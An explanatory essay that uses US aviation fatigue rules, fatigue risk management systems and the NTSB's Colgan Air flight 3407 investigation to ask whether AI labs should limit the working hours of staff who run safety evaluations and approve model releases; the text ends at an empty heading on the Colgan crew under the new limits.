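# Aviation fatigue rules and fatigue risk management systems as a model for AI labs

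## Fatigue, duty limits and the AI lab decisions at issue

Aviation fatigue rules limit how long airline pilots may work and set how much rest they must have before they fly. The current US rule dates from 2012 and followed the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. It sets fixed caps on working hours but lets an airline exceed them if it can show the regulator that it controls fatigue just as well by other means.

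AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also depend on a few people's judgement at particular moments, such as when they test a new model for dangerous abilities or decide whether to approve its release. Staff at some labs reportedly work very long hours, often just before a launch. If a pilot may not fly after a set number of hours, should someone who approves the release of a powerful AI model face a similar limit?

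The comparison is imperfect because a tired pilot on approach still has to land within minutes. Someone who is tired while reading a test report can usually stop and reread it in the morning, but only if the launch date leaves time for that.

### The agencies behind the rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes aviation rules in the United States. According to the FAA's *What we do*, it issues and enforces minimum standards for making, operating and maintaining aircraft. It also certifies pilots and airports.

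The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to its *Who We Are and What We Do*. The reference article *National Transportation Safety Board* notes that the agency has no regulatory or enforcement powers, so it cannot order anyone to make those changes, and they can take a long time. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), which set out the present rule, says the NTSB made recommendations about human fatigue as early as 1972. Before the 2012 rule, the NTSB was still complaining that US regulations ignored the body clock.

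The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, helps 193 countries agree on common standards. Each country then decides how to write them into its own law, which ICAO calls a sovereign responsibility.

### What fatigue is

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines fatigue as a bodily state of reduced mental or physical performance that results from lack of sleep or increased physical activity. ICAO's wider definition adds long hours awake, the time of day by the body's clock, and mental as well as physical workload. It appears in the *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators* (2015), which ICAO wrote with the airlines' trade association (IATA) and the international federation of pilots' unions (IFALPA).

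The difference matters for desk work. Someone who slept well but has spent eleven hours reading records of a model's behaviour could be fatigued on ICAO's wording, but it is hard to say whether they would be on the American wording. ICAO's wider sense fits an AI lab better, so fatigue here means reduced performance from lack of sleep, long time awake, time of day or long work. There is some doubt about including long work. Flight crews say that a heavy workload makes them feel more tired, but the FAA's *Basics of Aviation Fatigue* (2010) says nobody knows whether this sort of tiredness lowers mental performance by itself. It can make the effects of lost sleep feel worse.

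The FAA divides fatigue into three types.

- **Transient fatigue** comes from very little sleep, or a very long time awake, within the past day or two. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child and goes to work the next morning has it.
- **Cumulative fatigue** builds up over a series of days, each with slightly too little sleep or slightly too long awake. Someone who sleeps six hours a night from Monday to Thursday, and finds on Friday that simple emails take three attempts, has probably reached it without any single bad night.
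- **Circadian fatigue** is the drop in performance at night, above all in the circadian low, the hours from roughly 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. by the body's clock. A night-shift worker who slept soundly all afternoon may still struggle to follow a page of text at 4 a.m.

Cumulative fatigue is associated with sleep debt, the difference between the sleep a person needed over several days and the sleep they got. The FAA estimates that an average person needs eight hours a night. People do not have to make up every lost hour, but sleeping in once may not be enough to recover. The FAA's *Fitness for Duty* (2012), a circular advising airlines on how to comply with the rule, says that full recovery may take several days of nine or more hours of sleep.

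The three types can occur together. A sprint, meaning the days or weeks of intense work before a launch, could easily produce all three if someone slept too little for two weeks, then went a night without sleep, then made a decision at three in the morning. Each type needs a different remedy. A limit on the length of a working day does little about two weeks of short nights, and a weekly limit does nothing to prevent decisions at three in the morning.

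### Burnout and shortage of time

People who say they are exhausted by work may mean burnout rather than fatigue. The International Classification of Diseases classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, according to the WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019). It defines burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress that has not been managed successfully, with three parts: exhaustion, distance from or cynicism about one's job, and reduced effectiveness.

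Burnout overlaps with fatigue, since both involve exhaustion and can make someone worse at the job. But burnout takes far longer to develop than fatigue, which can set in over a single night and goes away with enough sleep. An evaluator with burnout could sleep eight hours, pass any test of alertness and still not care very much whether the last experiment ran properly.

A third problem is shortage of time, which is separate from fatigue. A fully rested team given five days for tests that need three weeks will leave tests out. Only more days, more people or fewer required tests will fix this. A cap on working hours could make matters worse if the launch date stays fixed, because the same few people would have fewer hours in which to finish.

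Accounts of life at AI labs tend to treat fatigue and short deadlines as one problem. "We were exhausted and we had a week" describes at least two problems, and an airline-style rule addresses only the exhaustion.

### Two ways to regulate fatigue

A duty limit is a fixed legal cap on hours of work, or a fixed minimum of rest, that applies however tired or alert the person is. Under *FAR Part 117*, the part of US aviation law that contains the 2012 rule, an airline may not schedule a pilot for more than 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 consecutive hours (one week). A flight duty period starts when the pilot must report for a duty that includes flying and ends when the aircraft is parked after the last flight. Before each period, the pilot must have ten hours of rest, at least eight of them available for sleep.

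One argument for a limit as blunt as duty hours is that people judge their own alertness badly. The FAA warns that they are often sleepier than they report, especially in lively surroundings with other people, and an office before a launch is a similar setting. The argument against is that a duty limit counts hours of work, while fatigue depends on hours awake. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who travels through the night to reach an 8 a.m. start and then works a twelve-hour duty. By the end, that pilot may have been awake for 23 hours, though only twelve count as duty. The law therefore also requires pilots to be fit for duty, meaning rested and well enough to do the assigned work safely, and to confirm this before every flight. Pilots must also use the opportunity to sleep that the airline is required to provide.

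The alternative is a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), in which an airline collects data on how tired its crews are and adjusts its schedules to match. The eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, forbids an airline to exceed any limit in the rule unless it has an FRMS that the FAA has approved and that gives "at least an equivalent level of safety" against fatigue-related accidents and incidents. The airline therefore has to show that its system is at least as safe as the limits. An FRMS still has maximum hours, which IATA, ICAO and IFALPA explain are proposed by the airline and must be agreed to by the regulator. They add that an FRMS may not be worth the cost and complexity where the ordinary limits already work.

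A fatigue risk management plan (FRMP) has a similar name but does not let an airline exceed any limit. It is a written plan, including yearly training, that US law requires of every scheduled airline. According to the FAA, the NTSB regards fatigue management plans as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

### Release approvers and safety evaluators

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. Safety evaluators design and run these tests and write up the results. They might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a well-defended computer network.

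Test results need interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices line up with California and EU requirements, says that its pre-deployment tests measure proxies for risk. It treats the abilities drawn out in a single attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record their reasoning and the conditions under which it might stop holding.

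A release approver is someone who must agree before the lab releases a model or uses it more widely inside the company. At OpenAI, several people share this work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a major release while safety concerns remain unresolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

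Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a comparable judgement in the company's published Risk Reports, which set out its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside review of those reports.

These decisions don't look much like flying, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. The following examples are invented. An evaluator misreads a low score on a hacking test, recording that the model lacks the skill when a broken tool had stopped it from trying. Another evaluator, working late, marks the last test on a long list as low priority because it needs a fresh setup and the earlier tests came out clean. An approver has a real doubt about a safeguard but writes "worth a look after launch" in the margin instead of withholding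 agreement. In each case the model is released, and it may be months before anyone can tell whether the mistake mattered.

The FAA's list of fatigue symptoms fits these cases fairly well. It includes lapses of attention, a reduced ability to assess risk or appreciate consequences, and low motivation to do anything optional. The FAA adds that sleepy people communicate less and less well, which may help explain the weak objection. But rested people make all of these mistakes too, so how much of the problem is due to fatigue would have to be measured. A lab also has checks that a cockpit lacks, since a colleague can rerun a test the next day and a committee can overrule an approver.

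### What different kinds of evidence can establish

An argument for duty limits at an AI lab depends on four claims: that long hours cut into sleep, that lost sleep weakens the kind of judgement release decisions need, that people with weakened judgement let through something a rested person would have stopped, and that a limit would prevent some of this without doing as much harm elsewhere. No single kind of evidence covers all four.

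Accident investigators can find out when a pilot last slept and which control the pilot moved, and few other sources are so concrete. But they can't observe how a rested crew would have flown the same approach, so they have to judge what role fatigue played in any one crash. A regulator's cost-benefit analysis is good evidence of what the agency thought a rule was worth and which provisions it dropped as too expensive, but because it is a forecast, it isn't evidence that accidents later fell.

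Laboratory studies make cause and effect much clearer because researchers decide who sleeps and who does not, but the tasks are less realistic. Pressing a button when a light appears is quite different from deciding whether an ambiguous result should delay a launch, and even the more elaborate tasks carry no real stakes. Field studies follow pilots and air traffic controllers through their real schedules and can show how much sleep a given roster leaves them. But employers do not assign rosters at random, which makes it harder to identify causes, and serious accidents are so rare that researchers mostly have to measure sleepiness or reaction time instead.

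Randomised trials in hospitals come closest to testing a duty limit as a policy. Researchers randomly assign some doctors to shorter shifts and compare what happens to patients, so the results include side effects of the limit, such as extra handovers between doctors. The results also depend on conditions specific to hospitals, especially staffing. A lab where only six people understand a particular test may not be able to hand work over at all.

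Reports from AI labs are the only evidence about lab staff themselves, but they are also the weakest methodologically. A staff member or journalist can establish that a team worked through weekends or had too little time for testing. These accounts rarely record how much anyone slept or distinguish fatigue from burnout or a tight deadline. To connect working hours to bad release decisions, someone inside a lab would have to compare evaluators' errors with their recent hours and sleep.

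## The crash investigation: Colgan Air flight 3407

Colgan Air was a regional airline that flew short routes for Continental Airlines under the name Continental Connection. On the night of 12 February 2009, its flight 3407 from Newark stalled on the approach to Buffalo and crashed into a house in Clarence Center, New York. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) traces both pilots' movements over the three days before the crash, using phone records, computer log-ins and interviews with colleagues. It concludes that both pilots were probably tired, but does not conclude that tiredness helped cause the crash.

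### The last minute of the flight

The pilots reported for work at 1:30 p.m. High winds canceled their first two flights of the day, and they did not take off for Buffalo until about 9:18 p.m. During the descent they chatted about ice and promotion to captain, which broke the "sterile cockpit" rule against nonessential conversation below 10,000 feet.

Shortly after 10:16 p.m., the plane was level at 2,300 feet on autopilot, and the captain had cut the power to near idle to slow down for landing. The autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, and the speed kept falling. A red and black bar on each pilot's airspeed display marks the speed at which the stall warning will start. The bar was in view for 18 seconds, rising towards the plane's actual speed, and neither pilot reacted. The first officer was lowering the landing gear and moving the flaps, which drew her eyes to the middle of the cockpit.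 The NTSB could not work out where the captain was looking.

At 131 knots the stick shaker went off. This device vibrates the control column to warn that a stall is near, meaning that the wing is about to meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the plane up. The remedy is to push the nose down and add power. The crew had time to do this, because a switch for icy conditions had made the warning come about 15 knots early. (The first officer had requested landing speeds without entering the word "icing", so the speeds she received were 20 knots too low for that switch setting. The captain did not question them.)

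The captain added some power but pulled the column back, which stalled the wing. A second device, the stick pusher, then moved the column forward three times to bring the nose down. He pulled against it each time, finally with 160 pounds of force. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which further reduced the wing's lift. The cockpit recording ends 27 seconds after the first warning.

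Tom Haueter, who directed the NTSB's Office of Aviation Safety, said he was "at a loss to explain" why the captain pulled back on the control column, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadly plane crash near Buffalo underscores safety gap, official says*. The crew first failed to notice that the plane was losing speed, and then the captain did the opposite of what he had been trained to do. Fatigue might explain either error, but the evidence isn't the same for both.

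### How much the pilots had slept

The captain was 47 and lived near Tampa, Florida. According to his wife, he normally went to bed at about 10 p.m. and slept for eight to ten hours. On 9 February he flew to Newark as a passenger and spent the night in Colgan's crew room, a lounge with couches, recliners and a television. He had to report at 5:30 the next morning. The following night he stayed at a hotel in the Buffalo area, and he left for work at about 5:15 a.m. He finished work at Newark at 3:44 p.m. on 11 February and had more than 21 hours free before his next duty.

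That was enough time for a long night's sleep. The investigators did not establish for certain where he spent the night, but they found no evidence that he stayed anywhere except the crew room. He logged into the airline's scheduling system at 3:10 a.m., to acknowledge a change to that day's trip, and again at 7:26. He could have slept at most about five hours before the first log-in and four between the two, in a room where other crews came and went. If he got up at around 7 a.m., he had been awake for at least 15 hours when the plane crashed, at about his usual bedtime.

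Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, estimated the captain's sleep debt at 6 to 12 hours, reasoning that he had lost two to four hours on each of three nights. Nobody measured his sleep on those nights. The first officer who flew with him on 10 and 11 February thought he was well rested and alert.

The first officer on flight 3407 was 24 and had recently moved to her parents' home near Seattle. On 11 February she woke between 9 and 10 a.m. Pacific time, which is noon to 1 p.m. in Newark. That evening she took a spare seat on a cargo flight to Memphis and slept for about 90 minutes on the way. She then caught another cargo flight from Memphis to Newark, which landed at 6:23 a.m. Eastern time the next morning. She told the captain of that second flight that she had slept the whole way, about two hours.

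She planned to rest in the crew room until her duty began. At 7:29 a.m. she texted that she was going to sleep, and at 1:05 p.m. she texted that she had napped for six hours on a recliner. She must have slept a little less than that, because she made a phone call at 7:32. Hersman doubted that she slept even five hours, since a flight attendant remembered talking to her sometime after 11. At most, she had about nine hours of sleep in the day before the crash, over three separate periods and none of it in a bed. She had been awake for about nine hours when the plane crashed.

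The first officer also seemed to be getting a cold. While the plane waited to take off, she told the captain that she would never have made the trip if she had felt like this at home. She said that if she called in sick now, she would have to put herself in a hotel. The NTSB judged that the illness probably did not directly affect her flying.

Both pilots' schedules were within the legal limits of the time, and the NTSB did not consider them excessive. Each pilot had flown 16 hours in the previous week, and the captain's working day on 11 February lasted just under ten hours. After the crash, Colgan Air said that any fatigue was not due to the pilots' work schedule, and that their rest periods far exceeded FAA requirements.

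Colgan was right that the schedule gave the pilots enough hours off, which weakens the crash as an argument for duty limits. The pilots slept badly in those hours, partly because of where they lived and where they chose to sleep, and a cap on working hours does not directly change either. Whether the 2012 rule would have barred this crew's schedule is a separate question.

### Why the NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause

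The NTSB first set out its test for counting fatigue as a factor in a crew's performance. Investigators must find clear failings of a kind that fatigue is known to produce and consider any evidence for other explanations.

The first part was fairly easy to meet. Tired people become less vigilant and respond more slowly and less accurately, which fits both the crew's failure to notice their airspeed and their reaction to the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The crew had also responded slowly to an altitude alert about three minutes before that warning. Colleagues described both pilots as competent, and one had called the first officer sharp and assertive, so they did not usually fly this way.

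But the crew had done other things well that evening. The first officer noticed that an earlier crew had not logged a daily check of the ice protection system. The captain broke off his conversation to point out another aircraft, and he resumed his landing briefing after a radio call interrupted it. Both pilots talked almost continuously, and neither mentioned being tired. The microphones picked up two yawns in two hours. The NTSB's *Fatigue and Commuting*, a staff presentation on the crash, described the errors as "not specific to fatigue".

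The NTSB also had other explanations for each error. About a month after the crash, another Colgan crew lost track of the same icing switch on an approach to Burlington, Vermont. They too let the speed fall until the stick shaker went off, even though an examiner was on board to assess the captain. Colgan's procedures made this error easy to make because they did not require crews to check their chosen approach speed against the switch's position.

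The Burlington incident is good evidence about the missed airspeed, though it counts against fatigue as a cause only if the Burlington crew was better rested. It doesn't explain the second error, because the Burlington captain pushed the control column forward and applied full power, and the warning stopped within about five seconds.

The NTSB pointed to the flight 3407 captain's record to explain why he pulled back on the control column. He had failed his first attempt at four FAA flight tests, in 1991, 2002, 2004 and 2007. At a training academy he attended before joining Colgan, instructors twice graded his recovery from an approaching stall as unsatisfactory. Colgan had trained him in stall recovery, but only in exercises where he knew the stall was coming and the autopilot did not suddenly disconnect. The NTSB thought his control inputs looked like "startle and confusion".

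A weak record doesn't rule out fatigue as a factor. Someone with weak skills may manage when rested but fail when short of sleep, and the NTSB accepted that fatigue can make existing weaknesses worse. It concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots' performance, but could not determine how badly, or how much the impairment had contributed to their errors.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. It did not include fatigue among the four contributing factors, which were the failure to monitor airspeed, the breach of the sterile cockpit rule, the captain's failure to manage the flight effectively, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing and managing speeds in icy conditions.

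### Hersman's case for naming fatigue

At the meeting where the board adopted the report, Hersman proposed adding fatigue as a fifth contributing factor. The board rejected her proposal two to one. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, argued that a crew can be fatigued without fatigue affecting how they performed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. Hersman voted for the report but attached a statement explaining her disagreement.

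The board already agreed that the pilots were probably tired and that their errors were of a kind tired people make, and she thought this was enough to list fatigue as a contributing factor. The majority had left fatigue out because nobody could say how much it had contributed, but she objected that the board did not ask this of other factors. Her best example was the crew's chatter. The pilots had not broken the sterile cockpit rule in the two minutes before the plane went out of control. The board still listed their earlier conversation as a contributing factor because it had created an "environment" in which errors went unnoticed, although no test can measure the effect of that conversation either.

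Her precedents make the same point.

- **Bourbonnais, Illinois, 1999.** A passenger train hit a truck at a level crossing. The NTSB said that it could not determine how far fatigue accounted for the driver's performance, but its probable cause still described his judgement as "likely impaired by fatigue".
- **Kirksville, Missouri, 2004.** A commuter plane crashed short of the runway. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably contributed to the pilots' degraded performance.
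- **Cleveland, Ohio, 2007.** A jet ran off the end of the runway. The NTSB named the captain's fatigue as one of four contributing factors, because it had affected how he planned and monitored the approach.

Hersman added that the Kirksville and Cleveland crews had also chatted throughout their flights. If lively conversation did not rule out fatigue as a factor in those cases, it is hard to see why it should have counted as evidence against fatigue at Buffalo.

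Hersman also compared fatigue with alcohol. In 1967, a driver whose blood alcohol was about twice today's legal limit drove the wrong way down a California highway and hit a bus, killing 20 people. The NTSB reasoned that he was not "drunk" because he had driven around town and talked with friends beforehand, and it listed alcohol only as a contributing factor. Hersman thought her colleagues were making a similar mistake about people who can still talk and function while tired. The comparison is limited because investigators have no equivalent of a blood alcohol test for lost sleep.

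The majority and Hersman disagreed about the standard of proof. The majority wanted evidence that fatigue had affected this particular crew beyond what the other explanations accounted for, while Hersman wanted evidence that the crew was fatigued and that its errors were consistent with fatigue.

The majority's standard is too hard to meet, because pilots who crash nearly always have some other weakness or distraction that could explain what they did. If investigators applied it strictly, fatigue would almost disappear from accident reports, whatever its real effect. Hersman's standard is too easy to meet. The known effects of fatigue cover most of the errors a pilot can make, so investigators would attribute almost any error by a tired crew to fatigue.

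Hersman seems right that the board was inconsistent, since it accepted a looser link to the crash for the conversation than it required for the lack of sleep. But that doesn't show which standard is correct, and the board could also have fixed the inconsistency by dropping the conversation from its list of contributing factors.

The whole board agreed that the two pilots had probably been impaired by fatigue while flying 45 passengers. An airline has reason to prevent that whether or not fatigue caused this crash, so the dispute matters less for deciding what to prevent than for estimating how many accidents a fatigue rule would avoid.

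### Commuting, pay and the crew room

The NTSB held the pilots responsible for using their time off badly. It also found that Colgan had not addressed a risk built into its Newark base. When Colgan surveyed its 137 Newark pilots after the crash, 93 said they commuted from elsewhere. According to their home addresses, 29 of them lived at least 1,000 miles away. The regional chief pilot, who himself commuted from North Carolina, did not know how many of his pilots commuted.

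Colgan's 2006 handbook told pilots not to commute on the day they were due to work. The 2008 edition, in force at the time of the crash, left this out. Its commuting policy covered arriving on time but not arriving rested.

Money explains some of the commuting. In 2008, first officers on the type of plane that crashed earned an average of $24,000, and captains $67,000. Flight 3407's first officer told her captain she had grossed $15,800 the previous year. Managers, unlike pilots, received extra pay for working in expensive areas. Many commuting pilots rent a "crash pad", a shared room or apartment near their base, but neither the captain nor the first officer had one. At a public hearing in May 2009, board member Kitty Higgins called the mix of commuting, low pay and sleeping in crew rooms "a recipe for an accident", according to ABC7 New York's *Pilots' low pay, long commutes probed in air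 crash*.

Colgan forbade pilots to sleep overnight in the crew room. In a May 2008 memo, it threatened penalties up to dismissal, and both pilots had acknowledged receiving the memo. But the captain appears to have slept there on two of his last three nights, and the NTSB concluded that Colgan was not effectively enforcing the ban. After the crash, the regional chief pilot had some of the lights left on at all times to stop pilots sleeping there. This made the room worse for sleeping in but gave pilots no better place to go. The NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to do more, including identifying which pilots commute, planning schedules to reduce their fatigue, and finding or providing somewhere for them to rest. The National Academies later studied pilot commuting separately.

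Colgan also had a non-punitive fatigue policy that let pilots refuse a flight by reporting that they were too tired. The pilot had to tell operations staff at once and complete a form within 24 hours, listing recent hours of work and rest. The form went to the chief pilot or a duty officer. A pilot who called in fatigued lost the pay for that flight if it fell above a guaranteed 75 hours a month. The regional chief pilot said he would ask anyone who called in repeatedly why they had done so. He said that only about a dozen pilots called in fatigued from May 2008 to February 2009.

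A dozen calls in nine months could mean that pilots were rarely too tired to fly, or that they often didn't report it when they were. Colgan's safety department had listed crew rest as a problem in late 2008 and noted an increase in fatigue reports. The airline's flight safety manager had drafted a leaflet on the subject, but Colgan never issued it because, according to the vice president of safety, it recommended changes to duty and reporting times that would not have been feasible.

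Fatigue calls rose after the crash, and Colgan's managers decided pilots were abusing the policy. In a memo of 30 December 2009, the director of operations wrote that "frivolous" calls had become the majority. From the next day, Colgan would no longer accept a call from anyone who had just had at least 12 hours of rest or was returning from days off. It would treat further blatant abuse as a disciplinary matter. The safety department could still consider circumstances that had kept someone from using their rest period.

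Some pilots may well have been abusing the policy, and an airline can't run if pilots can drop flights for no reason. But the new test would probably have applied to both pilots of flight 3407. The captain had been off duty for 21 hours and the first officer was returning from days off, so either would have had to plead special circumstances to be excused. Ten months after a crash in which both pilots had time off but too little sleep, Colgan's managers were treating time off as if it were sleep.

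### What one investigation can establish about fatigue

The Colgan investigation showed that two pilots could obey every limit on their hours and still start work without enough good sleep. It also showed that pilots can have a written right to refuse a flight and still have reasons not to use it. The first officer's remark about paying for a hotel is unusually direct evidence of this, although she was talking about illness rather than fatigue.

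The investigation covered a single crash, so it could not show how a rested crew would have flown the approach. Even with an exact record of the captain's sleep, his test failures, his surprise at the stall warning and Colgan's poor procedures could also have explained what he did.

The same problem affects counts of many accidents, because somebody has to judge the cause of each one. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review of the research, reports that 23% of major aviation accidents between 2001 and 2012 were attributed to fatigue. The Buffalo crash shows how unsettled such judgements can be. Later in 2010, *Managing Fatigue in Air Transport Operations* (Rosekind, 2010) included it in a list of fatal airline accidents with "fatigue cited". Mark Rosekind was by then a member of the NTSB. The label is defensible, since the NTSB did find that fatigue had probably impaired the crew, but a reader could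 easily take it to mean that the board had blamed fatigue for the crash.

Investigators can also undercount fatigue. *Seafarer fatigue*, a review of research on ships' crews, describes a study of marine casualty reports that found investigators had cited fatigue in only 5.6% of cases. The reviewers suspect that investigators often miss it. Sailors and pilots may really differ this much, or ship investigators may ask about sleep less often.

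A better method is to compare crews without deciding what caused each accident. Hersman cited a 1994 NTSB study of major accidents from 1978 to 1990, which found that crews who had been awake for longer than the median made more errors. No single investigation could reveal this pattern. However, the study included only crews who had been in accidents, and those awake for longer may also have been flying later in the day or at the end of harder trips, which could explain the extra errors.

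## The FAA's 2012 duty and rest rule and its cost-benefit analysis

When Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed in February 2009, the FAA had been trying to rewrite its limits on pilots' hours for nearly 17 years. It assigned the task to an advisory committee in June 1992, according to its 2010 proposal for the present rule. An earlier proposal, published in 1995, never became a rule. Werfelman (2012), in *Regulating Rest*, attributes the failure largely to the airlines, which objected to the projected cost and said there was too little data to support the change.

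Many of the limits in force in 2009 dated from the 1960s. In effect they let pilots work up to 16 hours a day, whether the day began at 8 a.m. or at midnight. Charter airlines could keep a crew on duty for 30 hours if they carried extra pilots. The rules called for nine hours of rest, but airlines regularly shortened it, and pilots spent part of what was left travelling to and from a hotel. Airlines could also avoid the limits on legs flown without passengers, because a different part of the regulations covered them. Three crew members died at Kansas City on such a flight, after a demanding round trip to Europe and a shortened rest.

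The FAA moved much faster after the Buffalo crash. In June 2009 it set up a new committee of pilots, airlines and scientists, which reported within 11 weeks. Congress then passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which the President signed on 1 August 2010. The Act required the FAA to limit pilots' hours on the basis of "the best available scientific information", publish a proposal within 180 days and finish the rule within a year. It also listed twelve matters for the FAA to consider, including commuting and the places where pilots rest, which were both prominent in the Colgan investigation.

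The FAA published its proposal six weeks later and received more than 8,000 comments. It issued the final rule in December 2011, nearly five months late, and gave airlines two years to prepare. The rule became Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations and took effect on 4 January 2014. It covers passenger flights by airlines that operate under the FAA's main airline rules. There were 67 such airlines at the time, and 55 of them had fewer than 1,500 employees.

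### How long a pilot may be on duty

The main limit is on the flight duty period, and it depends on when the pilot reports and how many flights the airline has scheduled. The hours below are for a crew with no extra pilots and come from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* as it stood in June 2026.

| Report time | 1–2 flights | 3 flights | 4 flights | 5 flights | 6 flights | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
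| Midnight–3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4:00–4:59 a.m. | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00–5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 6:00–6:59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 7:00–11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Noon–12:59 p.m. | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 1:00–4:59 p.m. | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 5:00–9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
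| 10:00–10:59 p.m. | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 11:00–11:59 p.m. | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot who reports at 8 a.m. for two flights can be on duty until 10 p.m., while one who reports at midnight must finish by 9 a.m. The night limits are shorter because those pilots work through the circadian low. Extra flights also shorten the time allowed on duty because each one adds a takeoff and a landing, the most demanding and safety-critical parts of a flight.

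The FAA also wanted to limit the length of the duty day itself, and it relied on two kinds of accident data. In studies of shift workers across industries, the risk of an accident was more than twice as high in the twelfth hour of work as in the eighth. For pilots, the FAA cited a 2003 study by Jeffrey Goode, who compared the duty periods of pilots in accidents with those of pilots in general. Duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common among the accident pilots, and periods of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common.

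The steep rise in risk that Goode found probably overstates the effect of long hours, because bad weather and mechanical trouble can both lengthen a pilot's day and cause accidents by themselves. The FAA noted that studies of truck drivers had found a steady but gentler rise in risk.

The FAA used these figures to justify ending the 16-hour and 30-hour days for passenger flights. It still allows 14 hours for pilots who start in the morning and fly one or two flights, which is within the range where Goode found the biggest excess. The FAA originally proposed limits that followed the most cautious of the committee's recommendations, then raised most of the daily limits after airlines suggested higher ones. The table therefore reflects both scientific judgement about alertness and compromise with the industry.

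The limits in the table depend on the approximate time on the pilot's body clock. A pilot counts as acclimated to a region after 72 hours there, or after 36 consecutive hours free from duty. For a pilot who isn't acclimated, the airline uses the local time at the last place where the pilot was acclimated and reduces the table's limit by 30 minutes. Some of the committee's sleep specialists had said that the body adjusts by only about an hour a day, but the committee relied instead on its members' experience that pilots who manage their sleep well adjust faster.

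A separate limit covers flight time, roughly the hours spent operating the aircraft. The limit is nine hours for a pilot who reports between 5 a.m. and 7:59 p.m. and eight hours for anyone else, according to the text that ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, publishes for its members.

Longer trips need extra pilots, who take turns to sleep on board. With three or four pilots, the maximum duty period ranges from 13 to 19 hours, depending on the start time, the size of the crew and the quality of the place to sleep. The longest limits apply when the crew has flat bunks in a separate, dark and quiet area. Airlines asked the FAA to count ordinary economy seats too. The FAA refused, because a study for the Dutch government had found that pilots were unlikely to get useful sleep in them.

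### Rest, weekly caps and night work

The ten hours of rest before a duty period start when the airline releases the pilot, so they include the trip to the hotel, but they must leave eight uninterrupted hours for sleep. A pilot who realizes that a late hotel bus or a fire alarm will cut into those eight hours must tell the airline and cannot report for the flight until after a full rest period.

Each pilot must also have had at least 30 hours in a row free of all duty within the past week. After a trip of more than a week that crosses more than 60 degrees of longitude, the minimum is 56 hours at home, including three nights.

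The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* caps flight duty at 60 hours a week and 190 hours in 28 days. The second cap averages 47.5 hours a week, so an airline can schedule a 60-hour week but not four in a row. The section also caps flight time at 100 hours in 28 days and 1,000 hours in a year.

Pilots may also work at most three duty periods in a row that run into the circadian low, or five if the airline gives them at least two hours during each night to rest in a proper sleeping place, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations. The FAA based this limit on computer models of alertness, in which performance got substantially worse after the third night for people who slept by day. It first proposed four hours of rest each night but halved that, partly because of the effect on small airlines.

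A longer break can also extend a pilot's shift. If a pilot spends at least three hours in a proper sleeping place between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., that time doesn't count towards the duty limit, but duty and break together cannot exceed 14 hours. The airline must schedule the break in advance and cannot then shorten it.

Pilots on call at home are harder to classify because they are neither working nor entirely free. The FAA had planned to count this time as duty. Airlines objected that the only task is answering the phone, and the FAA agreed that waiting was less tiring than flying. The rule still limits the wait to 14 hours. A pilot on an ordinary crew who is called in must finish within 16 hours of the start of the wait, or within the table's limit plus four hours if that is shorter.

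### Delays and fitness for duty

The rule allows for delays. If something unexpected happens before takeoff, such as an unforecast storm or a broken part, the captain and the airline can together extend the duty period by up to two hours. An extension of more than 30 minutes can happen only once before the pilot's next 30-hour break and cannot take the pilot over the weekly or 28-day duty cap. After takeoff, the crew may exceed any limit as far as necessary to land safely.

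The airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within ten days. If the cause of a preflight extension was within the airline's control, it must also say what it will change, and make the change within 30 days. The reporting requirement is useful because the FAA now learns about these exceptions, though it admits that a 14-hour day with a two-hour extension is still a 16-hour day.

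All of these limits depend on pilots sleeping when they have the chance, so the rule also requires pilots to declare before each flight that they are fit to fly. If a pilot reports being too tired to fly safely, the airline may not assign them to the flight or let them continue.

### The Colgan crew under the new limits

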